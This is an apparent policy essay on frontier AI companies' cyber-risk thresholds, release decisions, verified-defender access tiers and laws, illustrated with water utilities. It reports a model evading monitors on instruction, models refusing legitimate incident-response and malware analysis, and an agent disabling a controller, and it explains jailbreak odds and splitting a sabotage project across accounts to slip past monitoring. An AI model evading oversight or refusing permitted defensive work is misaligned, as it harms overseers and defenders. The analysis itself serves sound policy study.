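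A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten different ones would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. The case for release therefore depends on the other layers of protection. Four outside companies tested the model with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

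Monitoring, one of the layers, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. AISI examined related abilities before the release but had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, it paused some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work, and said it still planned to update the framework. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when it settled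 on a Critical standard and whether the rule covers a model that might be Critical, and OpenAI itself interprets the rule on both points.

### What the rating means for a water system

OpenAI's framework mentions hacking of industrial systems as a danger of Critical models, and the system card lists disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology or other critical infrastructure as one of three catastrophic scenarios. However, none of the cybersecurity tests described in the card measured an effect on a physical process.

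The closest test involved analysing programs without their source code, including *firmware*, the software built into devices. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. When Claude adapted an exploit to a new controller, Forescout's researchers had to help it with this kind of analysis, so an attacker using Astra might need less expert help. But someone who understands a controller's software may still not know which tank its pump fills. The Critical rating is good evidence that Astra could help an attacker get through a utility's office network, but weak evidence about what it could do to the water supply.

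The thresholds can also miss dangers to small utilities. Both Critical conditions concern hardened targets, but the attackers who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 targeted controllers exposed to the internet. Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, warned in testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that automation could make it worthwhile to attack poorly defended water and energy operators that previously didn't justify a skilled attacker's effort.

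Suppose an agent helps novices cut off the water in forty towns for two days, causing $2 million in damage per town. The total is $80 million, less than a thousandth of the damage that OpenAI counts as severe. An agent could make this possible without being able to defeat any hardened target. The thresholds that trigger OpenAI's strictest reviews were designed for much larger disasters, though OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms, so a model below the thresholds still has some protections.

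### Anthropic's three decisions

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI found clearer progress in exploiting flaws than in finding them. It still concluded in June that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

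On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In about two months, Anthropic had gone from withholding this level of capability to selling it with safeguards. The general release depended on those safeguards, since the capability had not fallen.

Anthropic became more cautious again in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Release therefore depends on evidence that the filters are better, even if nobody has shown that a new model has caused harm.

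Filters that are good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and a new model makes each missed request five times as damaging. The filter would have to cut its miss rate to 1% to keep the expected harm the same. If the filter doesn't improve, a company can keep the expected harm down by limiting who sends requests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

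### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold depends on how much a model helps attackers, not on what it can do alone. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This wording could cover an agent that helps many people attack weakly defended utilities, a case that OpenAI's two Critical conditions might miss. But the framework doesn't specify how much uplift is sufficient or give a figure for severe harm, so Google has a lot of room for interpretation.

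Google also sets a lower *alert threshold*, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. ConductAtlas, an archive of AI companies' documents, quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. If a model reaches the critical level, Google prepares a *safety case*. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes this as a detailed analysis showing how the company has made the risks manageable. Evaluators therefore look for signs of danger until a model reaches the critical level, after which the company has to argue that release is acceptable.

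That argument can take competitors into account. If another company's public model is at the same level and has weaker protections, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the competitor's release, judge that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and still protect its model better than the competitor does. These conditions address some of Williams and colleagues' objections to such comparisons, but they still depend on what OpenAI knows about the competitor's safeguards.

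Google has also released recent models in stages. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that the company limited Argon to trusted cyber defenders when it launched the model on 30 September 2026. It started the same way with the next model, Carbon, in October, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google's framework allows a low-risk release to a few trusted testers before the full assessment, so a restricted launch doesn't by itself show that a model has reached the critical level.

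### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models mostly require large developers to write safety rules, publish or submit them, follow them and report serious incidents. These laws don't require a licence before release.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Companies that sign it define their own levels of acceptable risk, promise to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow it closely, takes effect in January 2027.

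| Law | How it treats infrastructure | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Names attacks on critical infrastructure as a risk to assess; signatories report serious, irreversible disruption within two days | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| SB 53 | No separate category; covers catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
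| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | None; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The invented attack on forty towns would fall far below the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. The law also requires that the model carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover an attack in which a saboteur directs an agent step by step, even if the attack were large enough. The EU's wording suits infrastructure better because it includes models that make attacks much easier for people to carry out.

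California's SB 53 gives companies' own thresholds some legal force. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its published framework. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York came closer to letting the state stop releases. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

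Proposals in the US Congress differ on who should bear the burden of proof. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw some systems. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's August finding that it could not rule out a Critical rating would probably not have met that standard. For now, the federal government depends on companies' cooperation, and Google says it takes part in a voluntary process that gives officials access to models before release.

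### Companies as judges of their own models

Under all of these arrangements, the company that sells a model also writes the threshold and usually decides whether the model has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is unclear how much assurance safeguards against misuse must provide. It also objects that the threshold requires a model to automate attacks, even though a model could greatly help human attackers before it could automate their work.

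Companies can argue that they have the fullest access to their models and that outsiders can compare their published rules with their later decisions. Shared definitions would leave each company less room for interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on cyber thresholds, but this consensus is among the Forum's members, which all have an interest in rules they can meet.

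The Astra case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating, which delayed development and drew attention to the danger, so the rating is more credible than a lower one would have been. Its judgement that the safeguards were good enough deserves more doubt, because it allowed OpenAI to sell the model. That judgement relied on an internal report, and the public summary omits details that might help attackers. An outside reviewer with access to the full report could check the reasoning without making those details public.

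### The cost of too much caution

Restrictions also take useful tools away from defenders. Security staff often build a harmless demonstration of an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. A water utility without approval would lose nearly all of that help. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

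Epoch AI's index of cyber tests put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Meserole told Congress that the newest models were following a long-standing trend and did not represent a sudden jump, which can be read as a case for less alarm. A forecast from early 2025 had predicted a score of 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. But that test measures general programming, so the cyber index is more relevant to whether Anthropic should have restricted the model. Even improvement that follows a trend can make a model dangerous.

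*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a better argument for releasing closed models sooner. A developer can withdraw a model that people reach through its servers, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse occurs. This lowers D, the harm from releasing a dangerous agent. The argument is weaker for infrastructure, where victims may not notice an intruder and withdrawing a model can't repair a ruptured water main, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw.

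A delay does less harm if it is short and the company has said what would end it. OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about Astra's rating in 25 days by running more tests. A restriction with no stated end condition could last much longer, and defenders could not show that it was no longer justified. A company that holds back models until its filters improve can avoid this by publishing the miss rate the filters have to reach.

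## Who gets access, and to what

A company that releases a model still has to decide who may use which of its abilities. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Any paying customer can use Claude Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

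| What varies | Example from Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|
| User | People and organisations must pass checks before they can use Mythos directly |
| Capability | Fable passes sensitive security requests to a weaker Opus model |
| Tool | A code scanner runs on Mythos, but its users can't send Mythos their own prompts |
| Volume | On some plans, Mythos and Fable can use up only half of the weekly allowance |
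| Time | Selected defenders had Mythos Preview two months before the public could use a similar model |

Customers can pay to continue past the volume limit, so it is probably a way to ration computing. The other four restrict what an attacker could do.

### Verified users

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. Security workers can apply to have some of the blocks lifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers in its current rules.

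| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

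No tier permits physical damage or any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges in multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), without verified access, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The same model can therefore be nearly useless or very useful to an attacker, depending on the account. The test doesn't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate defensive work, because the challenges involved carrying out attacks.

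OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on several models, while Red adds authorised attack testing and specialised cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, who must switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol to get fewer refusals. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos even in its lowest tier.

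Daybreak is off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects, and in the Codex app, which runs OpenAI's coding agent, users have to switch it on before making a request. Keeping it off by default helps if an agent goes wrong during routine work, because the standard safeguards still apply. It helps less if someone steals an approved account and can turn the setting on, so OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key.

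These checks can establish who someone is and where they work, but a dishonest employee of a real utility would pass them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse. Both companies also monitor approved users, can withdraw their access, and limit them to systems they own or have permission to test.

### Early access for defenders

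Early access lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have a similar model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It added about 150 more organisations in June, including some in power and water. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

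That criterion favours companies whose products run in thousands of plants over the plants themselves. One fix to a controller's software can protect every customer, but only after each customer installs it.

The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. Even so, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June, the company had said that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws was now the bottleneck.

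Anthropic has since moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access. It also offers Enterprise customers narrower access through a scanner that uses Mythos to look for flaws in their code. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a suggested repair, and can't prompt the model. A suggested repair still reveals where the weakness is, so it also matters that Anthropic limits the scanner to code the user owns.

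### Judging three requests about a water plant

Suppose three users send requests to a model. One asks how water plants keep their tanks at the right level. Another claims to run a named plant and asks for a review of its control network. A third asks for help stopping a plant from supplying water to its town.

The stated purpose is enough to decide the third request, but few saboteurs would reveal theirs. Most would send the second request, so the model or its monitors need other information to judge it.

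The first request is general, and the answer is in any textbook, so a reply adds almost nothing to what a saboteur could already do. The second is specific to one plant, so an answer is more useful to both its operator and an attacker. Specificity alone is weak evidence of bad intent, because a legitimate operator also has to describe the plant.

Proof of authority lowers the probability that the user means harm. Suppose 1,000 people send the second request and ten of them are attackers. A verification scheme approves 95% of the genuine operators and 5% of the attackers. About 940 operators and an average of 0.5 attackers get through, so the share of attackers falls from 1% of all requesters to about 0.05% of approved users. The scheme also turns away about 50 genuine operators.

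The rule for releasing a model also works for a single request. A company should refuse when the chance of harmful intent is above W / (W + D), where W is the harm from refusing a genuine user and D is the harm from helping an attacker. In this invented example, D is a tenth of W for the general explanation and 500 times W for the other two requests.

| Request | Chance of harmful intent | Refuse above | Decision |
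|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 0.1% | 91% | Answer |
| Review, unverified user | 1% | 0.2% | Refuse |
| Review, verified user | 0.05% | 0.2% | Answer |
| Review, verified user, agent connected to live controllers | 0.05% | 0.02% | Add further protections or refuse |
| Help with disruption | Near 100% | 0.2% | Refuse |

In the fourth row, the agent can act on live equipment, which makes D ten times larger in this example. The calculation leaves out accidents, which make live access even riskier. Claude permanently disabled a controller while working for Forescout's researchers, who were authorized to test it. A company could let the agent work on a copy of the plant's settings, or require a person to approve each change. Anthropic's Red Team Access keeps real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm, even when the user has permission to test the system.

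Actual rules are looser than those in the second row. Unverified Anthropic customers can still have a model review their code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts.

### Projects divided into innocent parts

A saboteur can avoid sending any request that looks harmful by dividing the project into small questions. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a saboteur, and the project needs ten questions, each of which a saboteur is twice as likely to ask as another user is. One such question raises the chance that its sender is a saboteur from 0.01% to 0.02%, which would hardly justify a refusal. If the questions are independent evidence, all ten multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%, which gives someone who looks at the whole account a reason to investigate.

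The questions are not really independent, though, because an engineer planning an upgrade might ask all ten for one innocent reason. A saboteur can also split the questions across accounts. With five in each of two accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.3%. The Monterrey attacker gave different jobs to Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company could see the whole project in its own records.

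For Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context, so that it can catch misuse spread across conversations. This requires the company to keep and examine what people write. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its verification programme, unless their organisation has an exemption, and keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. A utility's conversations might include network plans and lists of unrepaired weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

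A 30-day record can't connect the first and last steps of a six-month project. A longer record could, but it would expose more if it leaked.

Monitoring by account produces false alarms too. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its monitor flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, who would make up about 92% of the flagged accounts. Many of them would probably be security workers, whose requests look most like an attacker's. Automatic bans would therefore remove many of the people the exceptions are meant to help. Human reviewers could catch some of these errors, but they would have to read more private conversations.

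### What refusals cost defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands, to work out what the AI agents that had broken into its systems had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial models' safeguards blocked requests for help with this analysis because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

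The company switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. No stolen passwords or attack data left its systems, which would have been an advantage even if the commercial models had not refused the analysis.

Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is good advice for a company with its own AI specialists and powerful computers, but most small utilities have neither.

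Individual defenders have had similar trouble. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to help the writer understand a piece of malware and referred them to the verification programme instead. Neither case shows how often refusals obstruct defenders, because people rarely publish accounts of requests that went smoothly.

Defense Access now covers both kinds of work. But even if Anthropic meets its two-day target, an organisation that applies after discovering an intruder could wait most of a weekend, about as long as the attackers spent moving through Hugging Face's systems. Defenders need to apply before an attack, and small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

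Some American officials and analysts are worried because the replacement model is Chinese. In a Bloomberg report by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, said the other open models with comparable coding ability were also Chinese. He wants companies and the government to give more defenders access to AI tools.

### Whether small utilities can use restricted models

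Small utilities can qualify for the basic tiers. Defense Access is open to infrastructure operators of any size, including municipal utilities, according to Anthropic's October announcement (reproduced in Spanish in NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*). Applicants need a paid plan, proof of identity and basic account security. The account security requirements get stricter on 15 December 2026.

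The higher tiers are much harder to enter. For Red Team Access, a utility's own testers need background checks, evidence of expertise and a formal security programme. A town of 1,700 people is unlikely to have such a team. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. Firms can also seek separate approval to do security work for customers, who receive only results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

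Checking the model's findings may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the model. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a review that read 50 million tokens and wrote two million would cost $1,500. If it produced 300 possible flaws and each took two hours to check, one person would need 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work, to check them all. Small utilities typically have one to three technical employees who cover several jobs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026).

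Legal terms could also deter utilities. OpenAI's terms from August 2026 require customers to cover its liabilities to third parties, without limit, if someone breaks the rules using their approved login. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt, which would help some municipal utilities but not private ones.

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, most of it for use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks and others. If the whole sum went to the 45,000 or so smallest US water systems, each would get about $22,000. OpenAI guarantees applicants neither funding nor access to a model, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

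Practical help may be more useful than credits. OpenAI is working with an organisation that shares cyber threat information to pilot training for water systems and public bodies, and Anthropic has a programme that sends engineers to infrastructure operators. Texas is offering utilities free assessments and help with repairs. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports on a new group that connects rural utilities with such resources.

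A utility that depends on a closed model can also lose access to it for reasons unrelated to the utility's conduct. In 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Once the weights are public

Verification, routing, monitoring and bans all depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, so they fail once people can download the weights. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but a skilled user can retrain it to comply and share the altered copy with people who lack that skill. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly half a year, so restrictions on a closed model mostly delay access to similar capabilities.

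The break-in at Hugging Face revived an argument in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. A US ban on using such models would have stopped Hugging Face from turning to GLM-5.2, but attackers abroad could have kept their copies. Limits on publishing future models could delay attackers, but only if developers in other countries also followed them.

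Stronger infrastructure protects against attackers regardless of which AI model they use, if any. The July attacks on American water systems exploited controllers exposed to the internet, and federal agencies advised utilities to disconnect such equipment where possible and improve their passwords. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky write that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene. Utilities can fix these problems without access to Mythos. The best models are more useful to the companies that write the controllers' software.

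A plant that disconnects its equipment may need more staff. Remote and automated operation lets the water plant in Concord, New Hampshire, run with less than half the staff it would need offline, a superintendent told the New Hampshire Bulletin (*Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers*, 2026). A utility could compromise by letting staff see readings from home but requiring them to visit the plant to change anything. PLCBench recommends a similar separation.

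The federal government has limited power to require such changes. The Environmental Protection Agency lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water systems, and it withdrew a 2023 attempt after industry opposition and legal challenges. A Senate bill would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year. If that were divided equally among roughly 50,000 systems, each would get $12,000 a year, too little to employ a specialist. Ten neighbouring systems that pooled their shares would have $120,000 a year, which might pay for a specialist they could share.
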